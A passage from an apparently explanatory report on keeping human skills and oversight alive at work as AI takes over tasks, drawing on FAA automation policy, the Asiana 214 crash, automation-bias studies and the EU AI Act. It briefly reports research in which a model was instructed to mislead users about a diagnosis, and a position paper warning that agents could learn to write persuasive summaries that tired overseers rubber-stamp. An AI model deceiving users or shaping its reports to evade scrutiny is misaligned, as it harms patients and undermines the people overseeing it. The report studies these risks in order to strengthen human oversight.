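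The FAA warns against blanket rules in either direction, such as never flying by hand at night or always doing so in clear daytime weather. It also warns that requiring too much automation may erode manual skills. Some employers now have roughly similar requirements for AI use. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that some workplaces require staff to use a set number of tokens (the small chunks of text that AI models process) or to log a certain amount of time on AI platforms. An engineer who wrote a code change by hand to stay in practice would fall behind on such a target.

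People can practice with some of their tools still on. The FAA encourages pilots to fly by hand with different combinations of systems on. An engineer could similarly trace a fault without the agent but keep the log search and the automatic tests, which would probably still work if the agent went down.

Some pilots get few chances to practice because long flights carry extra pilots who take turns at the controls. The FAA wants airlines to have specific policies that give these pilots regular hands-on flying. On-call engineers have the same problem. Faults arrive by chance, so one engineer might repair four in a year and another none.

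### Quotas and legal minimums

The FAA advises airlines not to set quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. It doesn't explain why, but quotas have obvious drawbacks. A pilot who was short of hours near the end of the month might fly by hand in poor conditions to catch up. An hour of holding a steady course in calm air would count as much as an hour of difficult approaches. And nobody has shown that ten hours is better than five or twenty. The same problems apply to Ong and colleagues' proposal that hospitals consider a minimum amount of unaided practice for doctors.

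But US law does set minimums for recent practice. Gan and Gan describe the rules for nuclear reactor operators and airline pilots, and the FAA lists the maneuvers that pilots must fly by hand in training:

| | Airline pilots | Reactor operators |
|---|---|---|
| Recent practice | Three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days | Seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter |
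| If they fall short | They may not serve as pilots | They must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work first |
| Practice for emergencies | Training that includes stalls, engine failures and loss of reliable speed readings | Specified abnormal events every year, in a simulator where necessary |

Reactor operators must also pass an operating test every year.

Unlike a ten-hour quota, these minimums limit who may do the job and don't push anyone to switch off the autopilot on a particular night. They are also fairly low. A reactor operator's 56 to 60 hours is about 11% of a full-time quarter. Three landings in 90 days is very little for the short-haul pilots in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study, who averaged about 16 in 30 days, but a long-haul pilot could easily fall short.

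These minimums count how much people do the job, whether or not they have help. The pilots' rule counts takeoffs and landings rather than time spent flying by hand. Pilots usually take off and land by hand, so the rule gives them some manual practice, but perhaps only a few minutes per flight. A reactor operator can meet the minimum with seven shifts in which nothing goes wrong. The minimums keep people familiar with the job, but they don't show that anyone could cope if the usual systems failed. The annual test and the practice for emergencies come closer. Gan and Gan similarly argue that, with AI, counting course hours or requiring people to click "approve" doesn't establish that they have learned anything.

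An employer could still copy the overall arrangement by encouraging practice, letting staff choose a sensible time for it, and requiring a small amount of recent practice for certain duties. If the employer only encourages practice, it is hard to check whether staff do it. Government auditors found in 2016 that the FAA was not in a good position to know how often pilots flew by hand.

### A day without AI

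The simplest kind of unaided practice at work is a regular day without AI. No AI Fridays, a web page aimed at software teams, asks them to switch off their AI assistants once a week, write code by hand, read the documentation and think problems through. The page argues that if AI really makes teams so much faster, they can spare one day a week to limit its downsides. The page also allows AI tools that review handwritten code, because people can learn from the feedback.

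It is unclear whether any team does this. The page lists one participant, the htmx project, which makes a tool for building web pages, and its author claims to have ordered the policy as "CEO of HTMX". That title appears to be a running joke, since other people use it on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and htmx's team page calls the project's creator "Head Grug". When the forum discussed No AI Fridays, one commenter noted that the author was pitching the idea rather than practicing it. Another expected few companies to accept the lost output.

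Some individuals set aside time to work without AI. In *No AI Mondays*, Adamakis (2025) describes starting a weekly day without AI out of worry about losing coding skills. A Hacker News commenter gave up coding agents for about a week, felt anxious without them, and only then noticed how much design thinking happened while writing code.

A serious objection to No AI Fridays is that a team would do a fifth of its work without AI. A bigger problem is that the payments engineers would typically spend the day on whatever was due. That would mostly mean writing routine code by hand, the one skill they decided to let lapse. Writing code would help them understand the service, but they would practice stopping a double charge only if one happened to occur that day.

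The software company Atlassian has a less demanding version with a different purpose. In its *AI Play/Pause Days*, a team uses AI as much as possible for one day, works without it the next, and then discusses how the two days compared. Atlassian tried this with about 120 people. On the day without AI, over 80% felt the urge to "just ask AI", and nearly a quarter reached for it without thinking. Afterwards, 92% felt more confident about when not to use AI, and 89% said their team had a clearer shared understanding of when to use it. Nearly half of the comments about the day with AI mentioned the effort of checking and correcting its output.

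These results describe habits and opinions. Atlassian doesn't report how well people worked without AI, or how well the same people worked before they had it. A test would be better evidence than confidence, because people can overrate their skills, as some pilots did with their flying. Participants could also make exceptions when avoiding AI would hold up necessary work. This is sensible in a business, but people may make exceptions for the very tasks they can no longer do alone. Atlassian also sells an AI tool, so it has some interest in an exercise that includes a day of heavy AI use.

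Still, one day without AI each quarter takes only about 1.5% of working time, and a team can use it to find out which tasks have become uncomfortable. The team could learn more if everyone solved one problem with AI and a similar one without it, and a colleague graded the answers without knowing which ones were done with AI.

### Planting mistakes in the AI's work

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing people while they use AI. It defines over-reliance as following an AI's advice on a problem the person would have solved better alone. In a reliance drill, the organization secretly adds a mistake to the AI's output and sees whether the user catches it. Many companies already test staff in a similar way with fake scam emails.

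Investigators can write the AI's mistake themselves or instruct the AI to make one. Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, to mislead the user about a patient whose second heart sound was widely split. The model attributed the sound to a narrowed heart valve and gave a plausible explanation. The correct diagnosis was a hole between the heart's upper chambers, which the model usually gave when it wasn't told to mislead.

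The main example is doctors who use AI to draft emails to patients. As a drill, the AI would insert a small but medically important mistake in perhaps one email in 1,000. The email system would stop the doctor from sending it and immediately point out the mistake. Doctors could suspend the drills when a patient needed an urgent reply.

At that rate, the drills would reveal little about any one doctor. A doctor who sent 20 of these emails a day would get a drill about every ten weeks, or four or five a year. A doctor who missed half of all mistakes would have about a 6% chance of catching four in a row. But a hospital with 100 such doctors would run about two drills a day, which would soon give a decent estimate of the share of mistakes its doctors catch overall.

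A doctor can also fail a drill either by trusting the AI too readily or by not knowing the right answer. Only the first is over-reliance under Hunter and colleagues' definition, since a doctor who didn't know the answer wouldn't have done better alone. To tell the two apart, the hospital would need to give the same doctors similar questions without AI. Reliance drills therefore give doctors practice in checking the AI's answers, but the hospital needs a separate test to measure unaided skill.

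Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that unannounced drills during real work are the most realistic but also the most dangerous. For something like nuclear command, they would allow drills only in a training environment. Staff might also become anxious about being tricked, start rejecting good advice, or switch to AI tools that the employer doesn't monitor. A conversation after each drill would help with some of these problems.

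The paper has no results, but it outlines a trial. About 150 medical students would each answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would have no AI and another would have AI. A third group would have AI with one or two planted mistakes, and would get feedback on whether they had caught them. Comparing the last two groups would show whether the drills reduced over-reliance and whether they made people too suspicious of correct advice. An hour-long trial couldn't show whether drills preserve skill over months.

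### Rehearsing failures

A simulated failure removes the AI or breaks something it normally handles, and a person has to deal with the result. Airlines have the most experience with this. Some maneuvers pilots must fly by hand in training are routine, but many are responses to things that can go wrong, such as an engine failure during takeoff. Basing practice on possible failures is much better than just picking a day of the week to work without AI.

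However, people can learn the exercise instead of the skill. The FAA warns that many hand-flown exercises are so familiar and repetitive that they may not measure pilots' underlying ability. It wants airlines to add unexpected ones, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without a flight director, autothrottle or guidance from air traffic control. It also finds that hand-flying errors during abnormal events often come from weak thinking skills, so a good exercise should leave the pilot to work out what is wrong. The Air France 447 crew had all practiced for unreliable speed readings in a simulator but didn't recognize the problem when it happened.

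A software team can set up something similar on a copy of its service. One engineer introduces a fault and cuts off access to the AI agent, and a colleague has to find the fault and stop the damage. The colleague may know that an exercise is coming, but not what is broken. The FAA recommends choosing scenarios from safety data, and a team could base its scenarios on its own past incidents and those other companies have published.

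There is some evidence that simulation works. Gan and Gan cite research in medical education in which simulation combined with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. They caution that designed exercises may not cover the range of cases people meet in routine work. An engineer who has done ten exercises on failed payments may not know what to do when the fault is in currency conversion.

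### AI that leaves room to learn

All of these exercises take time away from ordinary work. A different approach is to design the AI so that people learn while they use it. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues tried this with 60 people in driving simulators (*Proximal State Nudging*, 2026). Half drove laps of a racetrack and half practiced parallel parking.

Standard assistance blends the computer's steering with the driver's. The new method estimates how much a driver could learn from each situation by comparing how well drivers do from there with and without help. If help makes no difference, the situation is either too easy or too hard to teach much. The computer then guides the driver towards situations where help makes a big difference, and gives less help there. If the computer's usual share of control is α and the situation's learning score is φ, from 0 to 1, the computer's new share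 is α(1 − φ). If α is 0.8 and φ is 0.5, its share falls from 80% to 40%.

In the racing study, everyone drove two laps alone, then two practice laps, then two more laps alone. People who practiced with the new method improved their lap times about five times as much as those who had standard assistance. People who practiced alone improved even more, but they had more than twice as many collisions during practice. The new method also made people's driving smoother and closer to an expert's than practicing alone did. In the parking study, the new method's clearest advantage was in parking from an angle that people hadn't practiced, where those who had used it improved over seven times as much as those who had standard assistance.

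Of these workplace ideas, this one has the best measurement of unaided skill, because Srivastava and colleagues tested people without help both before and after. But each session lasted about an hour, and they didn't check what people remembered later. Steering a car is also closer to pilots' manual skills than to the thinking skills that most office work needs.

Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the method might extend to coding, with the AI adjusting whether it supplies part of a word, a line or a whole function. An agent could then leave an engineer the one function they can almost write alone. AI developers would have to build that. For now, employers can use a cruder version by having staff who are still learning ask for hints instead of finished code, as in the Turkish tutoring experiment.

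### Comparing the options

For a team of eight, the options compare roughly like this:

| Practice | What it exercises | Cost | Does it measure unaided performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI Fridays | Whatever work is due that day | A fifth of the week without AI | No |
| Atlassian's paired days | Noticing habits and agreeing when to use AI | One day without AI each time | No, only opinions |
| Reliance drills | Catching the AI's mistakes | A few minutes each, plus some loss of trust | No, because the AI is still there |
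| Simulated failures | Diagnosing and repairing particular faults | An hour or two each, plus preparation | Yes, if someone scores them |
| AI that preserves learning | The task the AI helps with | Little extra time, but someone has to build it | Only with separate tests, which Srivastava and colleagues ran |

Simulated failures seem the best basis for a rule, at least for work with recognizable emergencies. Reliance drills are a useful addition for people who spend most of their time approving AI output. A lawyer who drafts memos has few emergencies to rehearse, so a law firm might do better to have each lawyer research an old question without AI and compare the result with what the firm now knows.

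### The payments team's practice rule

The team starts with the failures it might face and picks an exercise for each:

| Failure | Exercise | Who and how often | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad change is live and the agent is down | Stop an unknown fault on a copy of the service | Everyone, for an hour each quarter | Duplicate charges stop within 15 minutes |
| Restoring the old code doesn't fix the fault | Find the cause from logs and code, without the agent | Two senior engineers and the two newer ones, for two hours a month | The engineer can explain the cause |
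| The agent writes a plausible but harmful change | Review a change with a planted error, where nobody can deploy it | All eight, twice a month | The team catches at least 80% |
| The supplier withdraws the agent for weeks | Write a small payments change by hand | Everyone, for half a day each quarter | The change passes the usual tests and review |

The newer engineers join the second exercise because they have never traced a fault alone, and someone will eventually have to replace the senior engineers. The last exercise partly reverses the team's decision to let hand coding lapse. Half a day a quarter won't make anyone fast, but it may help engineers keep the understanding they need to review code and trace faults.

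If each planted error takes ten minutes to review, the exercises take 72 hours a quarter. Allowing another 16 hours to prepare and score them brings the total to 88, or about 2% of the team's working time. No-AI Fridays would prevent the team from using the agent for 832 hours a quarter, although the engineers would still get some work done during that time.

Engineers can go on call only if they have passed the first exercise in the past 90 days. Those who fail it or have been away for longer must repeat it with a colleague's help and then pass a new one alone, much as reactor operators work supervised shifts before returning to duty. Engineers can postpone an exercise if they are ill, dealing with a real fault or preparing for a big sale, but the 90-day limit still applies. This leaves the timing to their judgment, as the FAA recommends for hand flying.

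Managers should keep the scores out of performance reviews. Otherwise engineers will have a reason to find out the faults in advance, and the exercises will stop measuring anything useful.

The FAA's objection to quotas applies here too, because nobody has shown that a quarterly exercise is frequent enough. Eight engineers are too few to find out. A company with 320 on-call engineers could randomly assign half of them an exercise every three months and the other half one every six months, then test everyone on a new fault after a year. If the less frequent exercises lowered the pass rate from 80% to 65%, the company would have a good chance of detecting the difference.

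The payments team should run its first round before anyone has time to prepare, so that it has a baseline. For the six engineers who learned before the agent arrived, the baseline will show whether they get worse from now on, but not how much skill they have already lost.

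## Can people monitor AI at work?

Regular exercises should enable the payments engineers to stop a bad change, but only after somebody notices it. On Friday, nobody was watching when customers started paying twice. Airlines make monitoring a separate job and assign it to a named pilot on every flight.

### Monitoring as comparison

The FAA describes monitoring as comparing the actual flightpath with the expected one. Suppose the crew has told the autopilot to descend to 10,000 feet at 250 knots. The pilot monitoring should already know roughly what the instruments will show, including the autopilot modes, then check the actual readings and act on any difference. Monitoring depends on skill because a pilot who doesn't know what a normal descent looks like has nothing to compare the instruments with.

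US regulations require airlines to define monitoring duties. Besides having one pilot flying and one monitoring at any moment, the FAA recommends these:

- Both pilots watch the flightpath at all times, whichever role they have.
- The pilot flying avoids distracting tasks, even when the autopilot is on, and hands over the aircraft before starting one that can't wait.
- The spoken exchange of roles includes a short description of what the aircraft is doing.
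- The pilot monitoring keeps up with the aircraft and the controller's instructions.

An airline's other rules can undermine these duties. One airline required an announcement to passengers whenever the aircraft passed 10,000 feet, which is when crews often get a new altitude and radio frequency. The announcement distracted one pilot at a bad time, so the airline dropped the requirement.

The FAA also wants pilots to learn rough figures, so that they notice when the computer gives a badly wrong number. A crew with plenty of time can check an odd number against another source, but one in a hurry should fall back on something simpler and more cautious.

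Many pilots add their own habits for checking the automation. Bhana (2010) surveyed 273 pilots at a major airline for *Trust but Verify*. Some said each mode change aloud so that the other pilot would look too, and one treated the automation "like a bad copilot" during mode changes. But another pilot said some colleagues were very good at cross-checking and others didn't do it at all.

### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

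On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reports that three of the 291 passengers died and another 49 people were seriously injured: 40 passengers, eight of the 12 flight attendants and one of the four pilots.

The aircraft was too high on its approach. To descend faster, the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode that instead started a climb, because the aircraft was below the altitude set on the panel. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode that doesn't control speed. The pilot flying, the pilot monitoring and a third pilot who was observing all missed the change of mode.

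At 500 feet, the speed was exactly right, at 137 knots, so a glance at the speed alone would have been reassuring. But the speed had been falling fast, the thrust was still at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute when it needed about 700. Asiana's procedures required a stable approach by this point, so the crew should have abandoned the landing. They realized at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, which was too late. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 777-28EER HL7742, Saturday 6 July 2013* gives the speed at impact as 106 knots.

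This crew had two pilots with assigned roles, a third person watching and a set height for checking the approach. The NTSB attributes the poor monitoring of speed to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Expectancy is awkward for the FAA's definition of monitoring, because pilots need an expectation in order to monitor at all but can become so sure of it that they stop looking.

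The accident is an imperfect test of monitoring duties because the crew's communication about the autothrottle was nonstandard, and Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described the system inadequately. Accident reports also leave out the flights on which the pilot monitoring caught the mistake. Still, an investigator quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation said that problems like expectancy and reliance on automation had appeared in other accidents.

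Pilots also miss errors in less dramatic conditions. In the industry sample the FAA cites, they missed 44% of data-entry errors. That sample seems to cover errors that led the aircraft off its path, so it probably leaves out many that crews corrected straight away.

### Why instructions don't remove automation bias

Telling staff to check everything the AI produces may not be enough. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on people working with automated aids and found that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals. They also found a related problem, complacency, when other tasks competed for people's attention, and simple practice didn't eliminate it.

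One likely reason is that checking a reliable machine is nearly always a waste of time. If an AI assistant is right 99% of the time and each check takes ten minutes, a person spends about 17 hours checking for every error found. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (Shukla, Bui and colleagues, 2025) studied online discussions among designers of apps and websites, one of whom complained that verifying the AI's work cancels the time it saves. Telling workers to check everything doesn't change that, especially if their employer also rewards speed.

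Sánchez describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large the effect can be. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 80% to 20%. The AI was fake and made far more mistakes than a hospital would accept, so these figures don't show how often radiologists go wrong in practice.

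### Recent experiments

More recent studies of people using AI output find the same weakness, though its size varies a great deal:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favorable view of AI.
- *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants identified something themselves, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. They switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other.
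- *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, found that lists of possible diagnoses from an AI helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. When the AI's answers were biased, much of the benefit disappeared.
- *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice left them less accurate than they were with no AI.

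A trial with real patients is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors whose patients had used the chatbot with notes by doctors whose patients hadn't. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which is decent evidence that the doctors weren't just copying the AI. But the notes might look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, and the comparison doesn't show whether they would have caught its mistakes.

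### More changes than people can read

People in most of these experiments had a manageable number of cases to judge, but at work AI can produce more than anyone has time to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer. The company came close after ten months.

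Total changes grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to deal with, and review itself changed:

| Share of code changes | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

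These shares understate the shift because the total grew so much. For every 100 changes the company used to make, it now makes about 310, and the number with no human review has risen from about 11 to roughly 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many without comment.

Even so, the share of changes that engineers later reversed didn't rise. Engineers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These findings are the best evidence against the worry about monitoring. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or perhaps people who approved changes quickly had never caught much.

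But reversals are a crude measure, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The number of reversals per developer rose, though more slowly than the number of changes. Engineers reverse a change when they notice something wrong, so the measure leaves out hidden security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. Engineers may also have given the AI the safer jobs. The study rules out a sudden collapse in quality at one company, but it doesn't show that the missing reviews didn't matter.

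The same problem is reaching other written work. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that reviewers of scientific papers used to treat clear, thorough prose as a sign of careful research, and that AI now lets people produce such prose without effort. A law firm partner who judges a junior's memo partly by its polish can no longer rely on that sign either.

### Supervising agents

Two pilots in a cockpit watch one aircraft, but an engineer can start a second AI agent while the first is working, and then a third. The agents' tasks then compete for the engineer's attention, and Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency under that condition.

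Agents also make it harder for engineers to know what to expect from code. An engineer who writes code has a fairly exact idea of what it should do, but one who asks an agent to "fix the failed retries" may have only a vague idea. The engineer then checks the code against the agent's own description of the change. If the agent misunderstood the task, the code and the description can match and both be wrong. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that links a small change to the wrong problem report. If the engineer approves the link, later agents write a misleading summary and may pick a reviewer with the wrong expertise.

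Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents also weakens the skills people need to do it. People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, lose track of what the agent is doing, and get less practice at the reasoning they would need to judge it. Training agents on users' approvals could make this worse, because tired users are more likely to approve confident, easy-to-skim summaries, and the agent would learn to write more of them.

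This is a position paper, and its claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is stronger than the evidence. Tiredness and inattention are well documented, but people can recover from them with a break. Lasting loss of skill is much less certain, as the colonoscopy studies show. The feedback loop through training is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk, not a measured effect.

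They also address the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent needs permission for actions in the middle of a long plan. That difference is real, but people may be adapting anyway. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt its coding agent more often than new users do, which is a small sign of adaptation.

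### Predicting before looking

Reviewers who lack an expectation could write one down before they see the AI's answer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, partly because people tend to agree with a recommendation they see before forming their own view. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which asking people to decide first reduced over-reliance. It gives less support to having the AI explain its answer, which can increase over-reliance unless checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone.

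In the Military Academy study, people had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, and fairly few of them followed wrong advice. The radiologists did much worse, but the tasks are too different to show that committing first explains the gap.

A full prediction would often mean doing the whole job, which defeats the purpose of using AI, but a partial one takes much less time. Before opening a memo about leaving a contract, a lawyer could take two minutes to write down that it should give a notice period and say where in the contract that period comes from. The lawyer would then easily notice if the memo had no notice period. This is similar to a pilot's ballpark figure, and it works only for people who know enough to make the prediction. The two newer payments engineers will need help with their predictions at first.

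People may also dislike this step. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users prefer systems that let them over-rely, so an employer probably has to require it.

### Planted errors

The payments team already plans to plant errors in changes for its engineers to review. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors as a signal that someone needs a break, a different task or more training. They also suggest tracking whether people approve changes faster as they get tired, or stop asking questions when more is at stake. Approving a 500-line change in two minutes is a fairly clear warning sign. But they accept that this is workplace surveillance, and that employers may be tempted to use the data to judge staff. Reporting the data only as team totals would avoid most of these problems.

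Small teams should be careful with the results. If eight engineers each review two planted errors a month, the team gets 48 results a quarter. If they really catch 80% of such errors, the measured rate could easily be anywhere from about 69% to 91%, so the team would notice a collapse in the catch rate but not a slow decline.

### Checks matched to risk

People can't read everything closely, so someone has to choose what they will read. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and track which code people no longer read. At the company they studied, reviewers seem to have coped with the extra work mostly by approving more changes without comment.

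The payments team has to choose which changes to read because it doesn't have time to read them all. The four GitLab engineers' changes averaged about 520 lines. If each payments engineer approved six changes of that size a day, the team would have about 25,000 lines to read. At 300 lines an hour, that would take 83 hours, but the team works only 64 hours a day in total. Reading just the three daily changes that affect payments would take about five hours, which is manageable.

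Matching checks to risk fails when someone misjudges the risk. For example, a change to an internal tool might be rated low-risk but turn out to feed data to the payments service. The team can limit this by closely reading a few randomly chosen changes rated low-risk each week to see whether the rating was right.

### A second AI as reviewer

A second AI doesn't get bored, and it can read everything. The best evidence on how well it checks work comes from reviews of scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. When an AI raised a point that the human reviewers hadn't, the point was correct 82% of the time.

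However, AI reviewers tend to repeat each other. Two AIs made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for a human and an AI. A third AI therefore adds less than the first, and agreement among AIs is less reassuring than agreement among people. A panel of three AIs made only about half of the specific criticisms that a human panel made.

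*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a trial at a large AI conference in which 54% of respondents found the AI's reviews useful and 20% didn't. But 49% thought the AI had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught.

An AI reviewer can also make human reviewers less careful, because it is one more machine whose lack of warnings looks like approval. Gan and Gan note that tests with known errors can reveal both automation bias and a checker that has stopped working without anyone noticing. A large company could plant similar errors in two sets of changes and switch the AI reviewer off for one set. Engineers would be relying on the AI too much if they caught a smaller share of the errors it missed than of the errors in the set reviewed without it.

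It makes sense for most employers to have an AI review everything and a person also review the changes that could do serious harm. The person should finish their own review before reading the AI's.

### The payments team's monitoring duty

The team already requires a second engineer to watch each payments change for an hour after it goes live. It could define that duty more exactly:

1. The monitoring engineer isn't the person who asked for the change.
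2. The deploying and monitoring engineers both read the original request and write down what they expect, before either opens the agent's code or its description.
3. The deploying engineer starts no other task until the deployment has finished.
4. The monitoring engineer runs no agents during the hour and does nothing that can't be dropped at once.
5. An automatic alarm that the agent can't alter watches the payments continuously. The monitoring engineer reads the graphs every ten minutes and writes the numbers next to the predictions.
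6. Engineers hand over the watch with the same spoken exchange they use for an incident, and describe the current state.

The alarm is there because people are bad at watching a graph for long. Bhana notes that vigilance starts to drop after about five minutes. Writing the numbers down serves roughly the same purpose as pilots saying the modes aloud.

For Friday's change to the retry code, the predictions might have looked like this:

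| What they check | Prediction | What calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Files the agent changed | The retry code and its tests | Any other file |
| Failed payments that succeed on a retry | Up from 60% to about 65% | A fall, or a rise above 70% |
| Duplicate payments among the first 1% of customers | None | One |

An unexpectedly large improvement in the second row is suspicious because some of those "failed" payments may have gone through the first time.

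The third row needs a much lower limit than the team's usual trigger of more than three duplicates in ten minutes. On Friday, 212 customers paid twice in 52 minutes. With only 1% of customers on the new code, the team would have seen two or three duplicates in the hour, too few to set off the usual trigger. If a single duplicate sets off the alarm, the team has about a 90% chance of catching the fault within the hour. If the service normally sees one duplicate every ten minutes across all its customers, the chance of a false alarm is only about 6%.

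With three payments changes a day, the team spends about five hours reading the code, three hours watching, and perhaps half an hour on the predictions. That is about 14% of the team's time, though smaller changes would reduce it. If nobody is free to monitor a change, it waits. On a Friday evening, that will often mean waiting until Monday.

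## Who would enforce the rules

A company that writes its own rule for monitoring software changes can also waive it. Suppose nobody is free to monitor a payments change on Friday evening, but a big sale starts on Saturday and a manager tells the team to deploy the change anyway. Nobody outside the company would find out. An airline manager has less freedom to waive rules this way, although parts of airline automation policy are only advisory.

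### What stands behind an airline's policy

Airline pilots need a license and must keep passing tests, and the FAA can take the license away. Some rules on automation are also law. For example, pilots may not use the autopilot below 500 feet after takeoff unless the aircraft's manual gives a lower height and the FAA has approved it. Another rule requires the pilot who isn't flying to monitor the aircraft.

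The National Transportation Safety Board investigates serious accidents. It is independent of the FAA, so it can criticize the regulator as well as the airline, but it can only recommend changes. It can also look across airlines for patterns that no single airline would have had enough accidents to see. In a 1994 review, it identified monitoring errors in 31 of 37 US airline accidents.

Accidents are rare, so airlines also collect information from ordinary flights. The FAA circular describes three kinds of program for this. In one, pilots report their own mistakes in confidence and usually avoid punishment. In another, analysts study the data that aircraft record on every flight. In the third, trained observers sit in the cockpit and take notes. The recorded data might show that a crew disconnected the autopilot at 8,000 feet, and a pilot's report might explain why. An observer might notice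 a habit that the crew no longer recognizes as bad.

In the US, the law covers only some of this:

| Safeguard | Status in the US |
|---|---|
| Licenses, training, tests and minimum recent practice | Law |
| One pilot monitors while the other flies | Law |
| Lowest height for using the autopilot | Law, with approved exceptions |
| Confidential reports, flight-data analysis and cockpit observers | Programs that airlines join voluntarily |
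| How often pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights | FAA advice and the airline's own policy |

### The 2016 audit

Enforcement is weakest in the last row of the table. The Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation (DOT) audits the department's agencies, including the FAA. Auditors visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81, for the Inspector General's 2016 report, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but they had no industry-wide analysis to support the figure. Only two of the nine airlines had analyzed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

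Two airlines discouraged hand flying in normal conditions, even though the FAA's 2013 alert had encouraged it. One of them told pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. The airline's managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments, so the policy left almost no opportunity to practice, even though it sounds like the FAA's own advice about choosing a quiet moment.

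The required tests had gaps too. An examiner said most pilots switched on the autopilot "as soon as they can" during a test, to reduce the chance of a mistake. FAA inspectors said they didn't know how to assess monitoring, beyond listening for what pilots are supposed to say aloud. Only five of 19 simulator training plans specifically mentioned monitoring.

Asking pilots how much they practice wouldn't have filled these gaps. The auditors cite the study of 30 airline pilots whose hand flying fell below the official standard, even though 80% of them said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet.

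The FAA was also reducing pilots' opportunities to practice flying by hand. Airlines had to use the autopilot at high altitudes, where aircraft fly closer together vertically, and the agency had introduced more than 1,550 procedures that rely on automated navigation. The FAA had good reasons for these changes, including safety and busier skies.

Nine airlines are too few to show how common any of this was, and the auditors didn't test whether pilots flew worse at the two airlines that discouraged practice. They established, however, that the FAA had no good way to find out.

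### What the FAA has done since

The auditors asked the FAA for measures of how well pilots monitor and for standards for judging whether pilots get enough manual practice. The FAA rejected measures as a basis for training but promised guidance on monitoring duties. It accepted the request for standards, citing a training rule it had already issued. The auditors considered both requests unresolved, partly because the FAA hadn't explained how it knew the new training would be enough.

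That rule became binding in 2019. Airlines must now train and test pilots on arrivals and departures flown by hand, which makes it harder for a pilot to pass a test by relying on autopilot. The 2022 circular also advises airlines to identify suitable opportunities for hand flying on ordinary flights and to review their policies regularly against operational data, which could include how often pilots fly by hand.

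Since the circular is only advice, the FAA can't use it to make an airline count how much its pilots fly by hand. The FAA has therefore done more to strengthen the test than the practice between tests. This may be sensible, because a test measures skill directly, but pilots can prepare for a test and then go back to the autopilot.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Most employers have no equivalent of the FAA checking how their staff work with AI. The closest general law is the European Union's AI Act, which applies both to companies that develop AI systems and to organizations that use them at work. Three of its articles are about the people using or overseeing AI:

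| Article | Who must comply | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, AI literacy | Developers and employers, for any AI system | Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | February 2025, with weaker wording since July 2026 |
| 14, human oversight | Developers of high-risk systems | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
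| 26, duties of users | Organizations that use high-risk systems | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | The same dates as Article 14 |

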